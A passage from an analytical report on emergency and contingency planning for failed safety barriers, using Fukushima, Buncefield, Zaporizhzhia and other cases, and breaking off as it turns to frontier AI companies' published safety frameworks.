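It was also unclear how far the plant's staff could act on their own. Under the plant's rules, shift supervisors normally made the decisions in an accident, according to *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of the committee's interim report. But company executives and the prime minister's office took part in some of the hardest decisions. On 12 March, a TEPCO executive at the prime minister's office told Yoshida to stop pumping seawater into Unit 1. Yoshida pretended to agree and kept pumping. He was probably right to do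 so, but planners could hardly write that kind of deception into a procedure.

The government had a command centre for nuclear accidents in the town of Okuma, about five kilometres from the plant. The earthquake cut its power and most of its communications, and many of the officials who were supposed to work there could not reach it. The building had no air filters to keep out radioactive particles, although a government review two years earlier had recommended better protection against radiation at such centres. As radiation rose, the staff abandoned the building on 15 March and moved to the city of Fukushima, about 60 kilometres away.

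As in Pennsylvania, the evacuation went further than planned. Japanese authorities had planned for a zone of 8 to 10 kilometres, but the government widened its evacuation orders from 3 to 10 to 20 kilometres in less than a day. NAIIC found that only about a fifth of residents in the town hosting the plant knew of the accident when the first order was issued. Yukiya Amano, then director general of the IAEA, wrote in 2015 that a major factor in the accident was a widespread assumption in Japan that its nuclear plants were too safe to have an accident of this size.

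### What worked at Fukushima

An earthquake in 2007 had jammed the door of the emergency room at another TEPCO plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. In response, the company built an earthquake-resistant emergency building with its own generator and filtered air at each of its nuclear plants. The one at Fukushima Daiichi was finished in July 2010, eight months before the tsunami. Yoshida and hundreds of others worked in it throughout the crisis. Without it, they would probably have had to leave the site or run the response from damaged offices with no protection from radiation.

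TEPCO's engineers planned that building after seeing an emergency response room fail, and they made the new one sturdier. They did not foresee three meltdowns, but the building was useful in an accident with a different cause. The government's command centre a few kilometres away had much the same purpose, but nobody had equipped it to operate amid radioactive fallout.

The four reactors at Fukushima Daini, about 12 kilometres to the south, came close to the same disaster. The tsunami flooded the seawater pumps, and three of the reactors lost their normal means of removing heat. The staff brought in replacement motors and connected the pumps to power sources that had stayed dry. About 200 people laid roughly nine kilometres of heavy cable, mostly by hand, in about a day. TEPCO estimated that this would ordinarily have taken 20 people more than a month. All four reactors were in a stable,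 cold state by the morning of 15 March.

No written plan described that cable job, so Daini is evidence for resilience in Wildavsky's sense more than for planning. The plant also had some luck, because one grid line survived, the water was generally lower, and the control rooms kept their instruments, so staff knew which reactor to help first. These differences explain much of the contrast with Daiichi, where workers also laid emergency cable, but in the dark, among debris and next to a building that exploded.

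Skill seems to have mattered as well. The government committee compared the two plants and found that Daini's staff made sure the next means of injecting water would work before they gave up the current one. Both plants belonged to the same company and followed the same national rules, so regulation probably doesn't explain the difference. INPO (2012), the American nuclear industry's safety institute, judged that neither TEPCO nor the wider industry had been prepared to maintain critical safety functions in the conditions at Daiichi.

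### Buncefield

The petrol tank in the first section is much like Tank 912 at Buncefield. On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began to fill Tank 912 with unleaded petrol. The gauge stuck at 3:05 the next morning, and its three alarms could not sound because they relied on the gauge's reading. The independent switch near the top did not work either. Petrol began to spill from the roof at about 5:37, and the vapour exploded at 6:01, by which time more than 250,000 litres had escaped. *Buncefield*, a report by the Competent Authority, the two British regulators responsible for the site, gives these times. EHS Journal gives a longer overflow of forty minutes.

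The staff had good reason to distrust the gauge, which had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. Nobody found out why it kept sticking, and the operations manager did not know how often it stuck. One supervisor had asked for a second high-level switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable.

The existing switch had a small lever for testing. After a test, a padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, because if it dropped, the switch would not respond to a full tank. The contractor that installed the switch thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering and left it off. A switch could therefore pass its test and stop working as soon as the tester let go of the lever, which gave the staff false confidence. The same contractor maintained the gauges, so the two barriers were slightly less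 independent than they looked.

The gauge stuck two and a half hours before the tank overflowed. Under a ten-minute rule for motionless gauges, like the one suggested earlier, a supervisor would have stopped the delivery by about 3:15. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm if the level reading did not change during a delivery. That night, the display for Tank 912 was behind several others on the only screen, and the supervisors were unsure which pipeline was filling which tank.

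A supervisor who noticed would still have had trouble stopping the flow. The screen showed a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. To stop the pipeline in an emergency, they had to telephone another terminal or use a manual call point on the neighbouring company's site.

When drivers and passers-by saw the white cloud, someone pressed the fire alarm, which started the firewater pump. A spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour. The alarm worked as its designers intended, but it was dangerous because it triggered the same response in every emergency, including one where vapour had not yet ignited.

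### One burning tank

Planners at the Buncefield fuel depot had assessed a fire in a single tank as the worst case, but more than 20 tanks burned in a fire that lasted five days. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the emergency preparedness for, response to and recovery from incidents* (2007) explains that before the accident, nobody had considered a massive vapour cloud explosion at a tank farm credible. The explosion disabled both pump houses and the lagoons meant to supply them with water. Fuel drained into one lagoon, which overflowed into its pump house.

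The walls around the tanks, called bunds, leaked badly. The concrete mostly survived the fire, but many joints had no metal or plastic strips to keep liquid in, and the sealant burned away. Fuel also escaped around pipes that ran through some of the walls. At the neighbouring site, heat reopened plugged holes that builders had left in the concrete. The operator had told regulators that its bunds met industry codes, although staff had already seen leaks in one of them. Fuel, foam and water ran off the site, and pollutants reached the aquifer beneath it. The risk assessments had allowed for the possibility that a bund might overflow, but not that fire damage might make one leak.

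The Board nonetheless called the firefighters' response impressive and attributed it to initiative and good working relations, since nobody had planned for such a fire. Crews came from 32 fire services, and Wilsher (2025) recalls in *Reflections on Buncefield* that they used 786,000 litres of foam concentrate. Most of the water came from a lagoon that might not have held enough in summer. More than 40 people were injured but nobody died, partly because the industrial estate next door was quiet early on a Sunday.

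In its *Initial Report*, the Board rejected the idea that better protection against overfilling would make good bunds less necessary. The Japanese power guideline was based on the opposite reasoning. A better switch makes spills rarer, but the bund must still hold just as much petrol if one happens.

### Missing, disabled and late

| Test | Three Mile Island | Fukushima Daiichi | Buncefield |
|---|---|---|---|
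| Starts from the barrier having failed | Partly. Plans existed, but only for a small area and with little detail | No for a long blackout | Partly. Plans covered one burning tank |
| People and equipment survive the cause | Yes. The accident did no damage outside the plant | No, apart from the earthquake-resistant building | No. The explosion disabled both pump houses |
| Acts before the harm is done | Unknown, since little radiation escaped | No. Unit 1 got water about 12 hours after the tsunami | No. The explosion came 24 minutes after the overflow began |
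| Named person with authority at a stated trigger | No. The role of the NRC's commissioners was ill-defined | Partly. Shift supervisors had authority, but others intervened | No. Supervisors could not stop the pipeline themselves |
| Tried under realistic conditions | No. Drills were insufficient | No. Drills had not covered a long blackout at several reactors | No for a fire of this size |

The plans at Fukushima Daiichi and Buncefield fail most of the tests, so they were formal in the sense used here. Three Mile Island clearly fails only two, and its main problem was that most of the area in question had no plan to judge.

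Planners could have used ordinary knowledge to write the emergency plans that were missing at Three Mile Island and Buncefield. Towns around Three Mile Island needed evacuation routes and hospital transport, and fire services near Buncefield needed to know how much foam and water 20 burning tanks would take. Soon after the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made emergency planning out to about ten miles a condition for running a reactor.

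A more detailed plan would not have helped where the same hazard could disable both the barrier and the emergency response. The generators and switchboards at Daiichi were backups for each other in the diagrams, but one flood reached most of them. Air filters would have helped the command centre in Okuma more than a longer manual. At Buncefield, the firewater pumps needed to be somewhere else. Planners can often find this kind of weakness by walking around the site with a map of the hazard and checking what would still be usable, but a reviewer who only reads the plan will probably miss it.

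The fire engines at Daiichi are the clearest example of a sound measure that came too late. They eventually pumped water into a reactor, but the fuel in Unit 1 had probably started to melt within about four hours of the tsunami. If one team had been responsible for this job and had practised it, the delay might have been much shorter, though debris on the site and high pressure in the reactor would still have slowed the crew. Similar improvisation succeeded at Daini because the state of the reactors left the staff roughly three days to act.

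### What people knew about tsunamis

All these omissions are easy to call obvious now. Lintern and Kugler observe in *Management by Hierarchical Control versus Mindfulness* that major accidents share a neglect of crucial issues that seem obvious "in retrospect at least". Hindsight can mislead these inquiries as easily as the ones into the oil spills. The estimates of tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi allow a fairer test, because TEPCO and the government recorded them before the accident.

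| Year | Height at Fukushima Daiichi | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 metres | The 1960 tsunami from Chile |
| 2002 | 5.7 metres | A method from Japan's civil engineers, based on recorded earthquakes |
| 2008 | Up to 15.7 metres | A trial calculation that placed an 1896 earthquake off Fukushima |
| 2008 | About 9 metres | A model of the tsunami of the year 869 |
| 2009 | 6.1 metres | A recalculation with newer data |
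| 2011 | Water up to about 15 metres | The actual tsunami |

The main buildings of the four worst-damaged reactors stood about 10 metres above the sea, and only one of the earlier estimates put the water higher than that. TEPCO's managers did not act on that estimate and asked the civil engineers' society to study the question further. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) treats the estimate as a trial calculation. The company defended itself by saying that the estimate assumed a hypothetical earthquake in a place where nobody had recorded one of that kind.

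That defence has some merit, because a manager in 2008 could honestly have believed that the estimate of 15.7 metres was too high. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable for the accident, partly because a seawall built to match that estimate would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from a wider range of directions. In 2025 the same court upheld the acquittal of former TEPCO executives on criminal charges.

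But a manager who doubted the estimate still had to decide how much weight to give it. A government research body had said in 2002 that such an earthquake had about a 6% chance of striking any given stretch of the trench off that coast within 30 years. Suppose the manager thought there was only one chance in ten that this applied to Fukushima. The risk would still be 0.6% in 30 years, or about one in 5,000 a year. Nuclear engineers often aim to keep the chance of reactor core damage from all causes below one in 10,000 a year. Lintern and Kugler give a rougher figure from historical records of about one such tsunami every 800 years, which would mean a chance of about 5% during 40 years of operation.

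People also knew what would happen if water reached the buildings, and they didn't need to forecast its height to know this. In 1991 a leaking seawater pipe flooded an emergency generator at Fukushima Daiichi. In 1999 a storm overtopped the sea defences of the Blayais plant in France and flooded some of its safety equipment. In 2006 a study group that included Japanese regulators and power companies considered a tsunami one metre above ground level at another of Daiichi's reactors and concluded that the reactor could lose all its power. NAIIC found that the regulators and TEPCO had both known of this danger since that year. The National Academies also refer to "mounting evidence" that the plant's design basis for tsunamis was inadequate.

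The dispute over tsunami heights mattered much more for deciding how high to build a wall, which is expensive and fails completely if it is a metre too low, than for contingency planning. Spare batteries, portable pumps and a generator truck parked on the hill behind the plant would have been useful whether the water came from an 11-metre tsunami, a 15-metre one or a burst pipe. This equipment might not have saved Unit 1, which had only a few hours, but it would have had a fair chance of saving Units 2 and 3, which kept some cooling for more than a day. Nuclear operators in several countries bought equipment of this kind after 2011.

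Part of what happened at Buncefield was harder to foresee. The regulators accept that the explosion was far more severe than anyone could reasonably have anticipated from the knowledge of the time. Petrol vapour from overfilled tanks had exploded before, at Newark in New Jersey in 1983 and at Naples in 1985, but the force of the Buncefield explosion puzzled experts for years afterwards. The operator had less excuse for failing to plan for the fire. It already knew of scenarios in which large amounts of fuel and firewater escaped after an explosion, but its risk assessments still considered a fire in only one tank.

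## Audits, exercises and emergency equipment

Accident investigators can explain why a plan failed only after an accident. Organisations can look for the same faults earlier through audits or exercises, and since 2010 the oil and nuclear industries have also bought equipment to use when their main barriers fail. Much of the evidence that these preparations work consists of completed forms and participants' reports that they were satisfied. Better evidence comes from a few full-scale trials, from reactor crews in a simulator, and from a nuclear plant in a war zone that has lost its outside power 28 times.

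### What an audit can find

An auditor compares what an organisation does with what its own rules or an outside standard require. At the fuel depot, the auditor might ask for the emergency plan, the date of its last review and the training records. All of these can be in order even if the foam trailer has a flat tyre.

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae had earlier described plans that serve mainly to let work start. In *Audit masquerade* (2024), they examine whether auditors look closely at hazardous work or mostly at paperwork. Their answer, given in the subtitle, is that audits provide "comfort rather than treatment for serious safety problems".

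One way to check that claim at any company is to read the corrective actions, the fixes that managers agree to make after an audit. Suppose an auditor reports that the foam trailer is missing from its bay. The manager can close the finding by buying a new trailer or by deleting the trailer from the equipment list, and the tracking system shows one action completed on time in both cases. If a depot closes all 40 of its corrective actions in a year, its completion rate is 100%, even if 36 of them changed only documents and at most four could reduce the size of a fire.

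Blewett and O'Keeffe argue more broadly in *Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (2011) that auditing of safety management systems has become a ritual. The failures they list include paperwork produced just for the audit, auditors who lack skill or independence, and too little involvement of workers. They also describe goal displacement, in which staff work towards a good audit score and lose sight of the hazard. Managers whose bonuses depend on the score have a financial incentive to do this.

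After an accident, investigators often say that better audits would have caught the fault. *How audits fail according to accident investigations* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) examines what such statements mean. These statements describe an audit that nobody carried out, so they are easy to make but hard to check. At Buncefield, an auditor reading the test records would have seen nothing wrong with the high-level switch. To find the fault, the auditor would have had to climb the tank and know what the missing padlock was for.

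Auditors who inspect a site can find serious problems. In 1984, an Alaskan inspector wrote that Alyeska put its spill equipment away for the winter, which no reviewer could have learned from the plan. But inspectors have time to check only a sample. If ten of a depot's 100 emergency items are defective and an inspector picks five at random, there is a 58% chance that all five are fine. A clean result from a small sample is therefore weak evidence, and weaker still if the depot chooses the items.

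### What researchers measure after an exercise

Exercises should reveal more than audits, because people have to act. Most of the research on whether exercises work comes from public health, where officials rehearse their responses to epidemics and mass casualties. Many of these are tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a scenario.

Surprisingly little research measures the results of exercises. The literature search in *Developing and psychometric testing of the evaluation tool for disaster exercises* began with 5,578 records, of which 123 were relevant and ten reported an evaluation of health emergency exercises. A 2025 rapid review, *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, screened 86 studies from a wider 2017 review by Skryabina and colleagues, along with 353 new search results, and kept 15. One of the 15 drew lessons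 from 31 tabletop exercises with American health departments, using participants' self-assessments, evaluation forms, debriefings and the reports written afterwards.

Participants tend to like exercises. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a health emergency afterwards. They may be right, but people would probably give a similar answer after any well-organised event with colleagues. The survey can't show whether an exercise improved the response or only raised confidence, and raising confidence alone may leave people worse off than before.

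*Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, on exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, reports that participants rated them lowest for identifying key gaps, the purpose that matters most here. More encouragingly, countries that had trained together said that the exercises improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. This evidence is also self-reported, and countries that organise joint exercises may have been better prepared to begin with, but it does concern a real emergency.

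Stronger studies are hard because large emergencies are rare. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* notes that the United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002 but had little systematic data for comparing the programmes it funded. To show that exercises cut response times, a researcher would want to compare dozens of similar emergencies, half of them in places that had held no exercise. Oil companies and nuclear operators have even fewer emergencies to compare than hospitals do.

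### Evacuation exercises near American reactors

In the United States, state and local authorities near each nuclear plant normally hold a full exercise with its operator every two years, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) evaluates the authorities' performance. The most serious failures, called Level 1 findings, cast doubt on whether the authorities could protect people near the plant, and the authorities are supposed to correct them within 120 days. A Level 2 finding is a poor performance that would not by itself endanger the public, and correcting it can usually wait until the next exercise. If people followed the plan but the plan was wrong, FEMA records a plan issue.

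The classes of finding separate a missed phone call from a failure to warn a town, which a simple pass mark would not do. They also make the most serious finding, Level 1, harder to issue, because it can become a licensing problem. The NRC relies on FEMA's judgement when deciding whether the area around a plant is adequately prepared. Evaluators may let a team repeat a task immediately after a mistake, which is good teaching but makes the written record look better than the first attempt.

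Federal rules require an exercise that tests as much of the plans as is reasonably achievable without making the public take part. Officials decide on an evacuation, test their messages and perhaps send a bus along its route, but residents don't evacuate. The exercise therefore can't show whether a real evacuation would work, which was what Suffolk County and LILCO disagreed about.

For years the scenarios were also predictable. Testing radiation monitoring required a scenario with a release of radiation, so participants knew that one was coming and roughly when. In 2011 the NRC told operators to vary the scenarios over an eight-year cycle. For example, one exercise would include an armed attack, and others would escalate very rapidly or involve no significant release. This makes it harder for staff to rehearse one sequence of events, although they still know the date.

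### What a scripted exercise leaves out

An announced exercise starts with a message that there is an emergency, so it doesn't test whether anyone would notice one. At Macondo and Buncefield, much of the delay came before anyone knew something was wrong. Advance notice also gives managers time to repair pumps, charge radios and put their best people on shift.

Decisions made in an exercise have no real consequences. A depot supervisor can say "I'm stopping the pipeline" without delaying any fuel, and nobody will ask the next morning whether it was necessary. The exercise shows that the supervisor knows the rule, but it provides little evidence of whether they would follow it at three in the morning with a customer waiting.

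An exercise can also repeat the plan's omissions, because the person who writes the script has usually read the plan and may have written it. If the planner never considered that the fire pumps could lose power, the pumps will work in the exercise too. Most exercises end within a day or two, so they can't reveal a shortage that begins in the second week.

Unannounced checks help with some of this. Suppose a company keeps its response barge ready for the summer half of the year and lays it up for the winter half. The barge will pass every drill the company knows about in advance, but four surprise drills on random dates would have a 94% chance of catching it unready at least once.

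American regulators hold unannounced spill drills, but most are small. The Coast Guard's generally last about four hours, and the rules cap the simulated spill at 50 barrels, roughly a five-thousandth of what the Exxon Valdez lost. A company that passes is normally exempt from another for three years. These limits are reasonable because a large surprise deployment is expensive and can injure people. But they mean that regulators learn least about the response to a very large spill from the drills that best show whether crews are ready.

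### Fourteen reactor crews in a simulator

Reactor operators have full simulators, so they can practise severe accidents far more often than oil crews can. Researchers have used the simulators to see how much competent crews differ.

*International HRA Empirical Study*, by Bye, Lois and colleagues, reports on an experiment at the Halden Reactor Project, a research centre in Norway. In late 2006, 14 three-person crews of licensed operators each worked through four simulated accidents, an easier and a harder version of each of two faults. In one fault, the water supply to the steam generators failed completely. In the other, a tube broke inside a steam generator and let radioactive water from the reactor leak into the clean side of the plant, so the crew had to work out which generator was leaking and isolate it.

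In the easier version, the crews isolated the correct generator in roughly 10 to 21 minutes, and one of the 14 crews exceeded the researchers' 20-minute limit. In the harder version, a steam pipe broke first and the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak were missing. The crews then took between about 20 and 45 minutes, and seven of the 14 exceeded a 25-minute limit. All the crews were licensed and had procedures to follow, but in both versions the slowest took more than twice as long as the fastest.

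Ordinary exercises usually involve only the crew on duty, so a pass may not show how the other crews would do. Suppose a plant has six crews and three of them would be too slow in an accident with misleading instruments. If an exercise simulates that accident with one crew chosen at random, the plant has an even chance of passing. Managers who want to know how the plant would do have to test every crew, and include a version of the accident in which the usual clue is missing.

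The experiment's main purpose was to check the methods that analysts use to predict human error, which supply some of the numbers in a nuclear risk assessment. Thirteen teams predicted how the crews would do, using 13 methods between them. The NRC's summary report compared the predictions with the crews' performance to identify strengths and weaknesses of each method. Most such methods describe an average crew and treat the differences between crews as random variation. That may be acceptable when an analyst estimates risk over many reactors and many years, but a contingency plan has to work with whichever crew is in the control room.

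Fourteen crews is a large sample for an experiment like this, but too small to estimate a failure rate precisely. Even if none of them had failed a task, the true failure rate could have been as high as 19%. Crews in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, so they probably responded faster than they would on a quiet night at their own plant.

### Capping stacks

A capping stack, the kind of device that stopped the flow at Macondo, closes a well whose blowout preventer has failed. Engineers attach it with its valves open, so that oil passes through and doesn't push the stack aside, and then close the valves one by one.

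Since October 2010, companies seeking an American permit to drill in deep water have had to show that they have enforceable contracts for containment equipment (Department of the Interior, *Salazar Directs Deepwater Oil and Gas Containment Exercise*, 2012). Two groups of companies in the Gulf of Mexico keep capping stacks ashore for their members.

At first regulators tested the stacks only at the surface. A statement from the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which now regulates offshore drilling, described the full-scale trial that began on 24 July 2012. The Marine Well Containment Company, one of the two groups, took a 30-foot, 100-ton stack from its store near Houston to a site nearly 200 miles offshore. Crews lowered it through almost 7,000 feet of water, connected it to a dummy wellhead and pressurised it to 10,000 pounds per square inch, which it held.

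The crews also had a problem with a separate unit that supplies the hydraulic fluid for closing the stack. The mats that keep the unit from sinking into the mud needed better fastening, and the crews found a way around this. The fault was minor, but nobody could have found it in a yard in Texas, which is a good argument for full-scale trials.

The trial was only partly a surprise, although BSEE called it "unannounced". Two months earlier, on 24 May, the Department of the Interior had publicly ordered the same company to carry it out and said it would happen that summer. The company presumably didn't know the exact day, but it had plenty of time to check its equipment. The trial was therefore a good test of the stack but not of how ready the company was.

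The dummy wellhead had no oil or gas coming out and no wrecked rig around it. In a real blowout, a crew would have to clear debris first and work in a plume of oil, and gas might reach the ships on the surface. Closing the valves could also be unsafe if the well's steel lining had cracked, as engineers feared in 2010. BSEE reported another success in 2013, when the second group deployed its own, smaller stack for the oil company Noble Energy. Two successes in two attempts are encouraging but statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%.

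Even a capping stack that works perfectly takes time to arrive. The Department of the Interior's *BSEE Launches Deepwater Oil and Gas Containment Exercise* (2012) describes the first trial as a multi-week exercise. A company that relies on a stack is therefore planning for a spill lasting weeks, compared with 87 days for the Deepwater Horizon spill. That is a very large improvement, but the spill would still hurt that year's fishing near the well.

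### Portable pumps and generators

The American nuclear industry's equivalent is called FLEX, short for diverse and flexible coping strategies. The NRC ordered it in March 2012, a year after Fukushima. Each plant must show how it would keep its fuel cool if every reactor on the site lost all alternating-current power and its normal supply of cooling water at the same time.

The plant's staff work in three phases. They begin with whatever still runs without alternating current, such as batteries and pumps driven by the reactor's steam. Before the batteries run down, they bring out portable pumps and generators and connect them to fittings installed for the purpose. After about a day, heavier equipment starts to arrive from national stores in Memphis and Phoenix. Plants keep at least one more set of the main portable equipment than they need. They store the equipment in a strengthened building,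 or spread it among sites far enough apart that one tornado is unlikely to destroy it all.

The FLEX plan is much closer to adequate than anything Fukushima Daiichi had in 2011. It assumes the barrier has failed and doesn't depend on knowing why. It also gives the supervisor a trigger for acting. If staff can't restore power within roughly an hour, they are to declare a long outage and start the FLEX procedures. The weak point is probably practice, because crews mostly run short tests of single pieces of equipment. No American plant has yet had to rely on FLEX to keep a damaged reactor from melting.

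When the NRC was deciding how much of this to write into permanent rules, its staff wanted to include the severe accident management guidelines, which tell operators what to do once fuel has started to melt. Plants had written these voluntarily in the 1990s, and inspectors who checked them after Fukushima found that upkeep and training varied. In 2015 the commissioners decided to leave the guidelines voluntary. Under NRC rules, a new requirement for existing plants generally has to bring a substantial gain in safety that justifies its cost. Requiring the guidelines could hardly meet that test, because the calculated probability of a meltdown is so low. The staff had conceded this and argued for the requirement on grounds of defence in depth.

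The decision has a reasonable defence. Although the guidelines are voluntary, the owners promised in writing to keep them up to date, and inspectors still look at them. Commissioners could also argue that money spent on preventing a meltdown does more good than money spent on managing one. But that argument depends on the calculated probability of a meltdown, which can be far too low if the calculation misses a shared cause of failure.

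In January 2019 the commissioners approved the final rule by three votes to two. They made the core of FLEX permanent but removed a proposal that every plant protect the equipment against floods and earthquakes as severe as the newer estimates. The NRC had told plants to recalculate those hazards after 2011, and at many sites the new figures were higher than the ones the plant was designed for. The majority preferred to deal with the difference plant by plant. The rule therefore lets a plant protect its emergency pumps only against the flood in its original design, even though a higher flood is among the likelier reasons for needing them. Some plants may have gone further after their own reviews, so the harm depends on the site.

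### Zaporizhzhia

The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in southern Ukraine, Europe's largest, has become an experiment that nobody would design. Russian forces have held the plant, which is on the front line, since March 2022. Its six reactors no longer produce electricity, but their fuel and the used fuel in the storage pools still need cooling. Diesel generators provide backup power for the cooling.

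Shelling has often cut the power lines to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. IAEA's *Update 114* (2022) describes a night in October 2022 when damage to the last working main line left the plant on its generators. By December 2023 the plant had lost all outside power eight times, according to IAEA's *Update 200* (2023). The first ten losses came over about 43 months of war, or about one every four months. Another 18 followed in the next 14 months, or roughly one every three and a half weeks. Fakti.bg's *Ninth Ceasefire to Restore Power to the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* reports that more than half of the 28 occurred in the last seven months of that period.

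| Outage began | Number in the war | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2025 | 10th | One month |
| August 2026 | Between the 11th and the 26th | 18 days |
| 8 November 2026 | 27th | About 10 hours |
| 25 November 2026 | 28th | 10 days |

The long outage of autumn 2025 started when fighting damaged the plant's only remaining power line, about 1.5 kilometres from the site. The generators started automatically (China Daily, 2025). A week later, eight were running, nine were on standby and three were under maintenance, according to UNITED24 Media's *IAEA urges swift power restoration*. Staff rotated them so that each could be serviced. Both sides said they were ready to repair lines, and the plant had the people and spare parts (Global Issues, *Ukraine*, 2025), but the fighting kept repair crews away. Power returned on 23 October, after a local ceasefire.

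As far as the IAEA has reported, the generators have carried the load in all 28 outages. This is much better evidence than a one-hour test, since several of the outages lasted for days, but it is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 10% per outage. The plant also has advantages that most plants would lack. It needs only a few of its roughly 20 generators, and the IAEA's *Update 282* (2025) describes international experts watching staff test them.

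The plant also has more time to restore power if it fails. A reactor of this size gives off something like 40 megawatts of heat an hour after shutdown, but well under one megawatt after three years. Global Issues reports the IAEA's view that the danger is therefore lower than at a working plant. The fuel could still melt if all power failed and nobody restored it in time, so the plant keeps mobile generators. The record therefore provides a good deal of evidence about diesel engines, but much less about whether the staff could prevent a meltdown in a reactor that had been running an hour earlier.

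Fuel for the generators has turned out to be the main weakness. Military activity postponed a diesel delivery planned for May 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern over diesel supply for Zaporizhzhia generators*. World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026) describes an outage during which, in late August, staff brought in several dozen tonnes of diesel from two nearby stores.

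World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that when the plant lost off-site power for the 28th time, four generators started and staff soon shut down two of them. To save resources, staff also turned off the site's heating in late November and stopped all the pumps that remove heat from the reactors. They planned to restart the pumps from time to time as the water warmed. Temperatures were still within normal limits.

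In that state the plant had enough diesel for more than ten days. In autumn 2025 it also had about ten days' worth, but with eight generators running. If each generator burns a similar amount, the stock in 2026 may have been only a fraction of the earlier one. Comparing the days of supply without the number of generators running would miss this difference. Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026) reports that 100 tonnes of diesel arrived by 1 December, reportedly the first delivery since March, and that crews repaired the line on 5 December under another ceasefire.

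The Zaporizhzhia plant's better power line, which carries 750 kilovolts, went out of service on 24 March. Crews finished repairing it in June, after months of negotiation. They could not switch it on because a substation 100 kilometres away was damaged, according to World Nuclear News' *Substation damage delaying operation of repaired Zaporizhzhia power line, says IAEA* (2026). At the start of December the plant was again relying on one line.

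Japan's old guideline assumed that somebody would soon repair the grid. That assumption has failed repeatedly at Zaporizhzhia, because the war that cuts the power lines also keeps repair crews and fuel trucks away. The Kyiv Independent's *Localized ceasefire in effect for crucial Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant repairs* reports that the IAEA now proposes to escort diesel convoys and watch them unload. The most important part of the response has become negotiating with two armies, which a nuclear plant's emergency plan would not normally include.

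| Test | Capping stacks in the Gulf | FLEX at US plants | Backup power at Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from the barrier having failed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People and equipment survive the cause | Probably. The stacks are ashore, though damage to the well could prevent their use | Mostly. Protection against the newer flood estimates varies by plant | Partly. The generators have survived, but fighting blocks fuel and repairs |
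| Acts before the harm is done | No. Oil flows until the stack arrives | Probably, if installed cooling lasts long enough | Yes so far, with reactors that have long been shut down |
| Named person with authority at a stated trigger | Partly. The company must act, but officials may have to approve closing the well | Yes, the shift supervisor | Yes for the generators, which start by themselves. No for repairs and fuel |
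| Tried under realistic conditions | Partly. Two full-scale trials, neither on a flowing well | Partly. Crews test single items, mostly briefly | Yes, in 28 real losses |

None of the three is a formal plan in the sense used here, but all are better than what BP, Alyeska or TEPCO had. This suggests that industries can prepare seriously for a barrier to fail once they have seen it happen.

### Preparing for the last accident

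Sceptics object that each industry prepares for the accident it has just had. Oil companies bought capping stacks after a blowout that needed one, and nuclear operators bought portable pumps after a flood. The sceptics expect the next accident to be different and the new equipment to go unused.

The criticism is fair for capping stacks. A stack works in only one kind of accident, where a deepwater well is flowing through a wellhead still sound enough to hold the stack. It would be no use in a tanker spill, and little use if oil were coming up through the seabed around the well.

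Portable pumps and generators meet a need that many accidents share. A reactor without power needs electricity and water whether the cause was a tsunami, a tornado, a switchroom fire or artillery. After Fukushima, Ukraine bought mobile generators for its nuclear plants, mainly to prepare for natural disasters. They are now held in reserve at Zaporizhzhia during a war. Similarly, TEPCO's earthquake-resistant building proved useful in a flood.

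Suppose serious accidents have ten equally likely causes. A device built for the last accident works 90% of the time, but only against one of the causes, so it helps in 9% of accidents. A set of portable pumps works only half the time but can be used against eight of the causes, so it helps in 40%. The pumps are the better purchase even though they are much less reliable.

General-purpose pumps and generators still need diesel, a passable road and people who know where the fittings are. If five of the eight causes also block the road and there is little fuel on the site, the pumps help in only 15% of accidents. Planners who answer the sceptics by stocking versatile equipment should also be able to say how many days it would run if no truck could reach the site.

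## What AI developers' published plans contain

AI developers have no diesel tanks or capping stacks to inspect, so an outsider who wants to know what these companies would do if their safeguards failed has to start with what they publish. Most of this material is in frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies on how to test models for severe risks and what to do about those risks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

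### Rules for dangerous models

Most of these frameworks consist of conditional rules. The company tests a new model for dangerous abilities, and if the model crosses a threshold, the company must have stronger safeguards ready before going further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) calls the threshold a key risk indicator and the standard the safeguards must meet a key control indicator. Under a hypothetical rule, if a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, its filters must stop 999 out of 1,000 such requests in testing.

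That rule belongs on the left of a bow-tie diagram, among the preventive barriers. It doesn't cover what the company does when someone finds a reliable way past the filter. A fuel depot with the same kind of rule would fit a better switch to every large tank but have no plan for a tank overflowing.

### Anthropic

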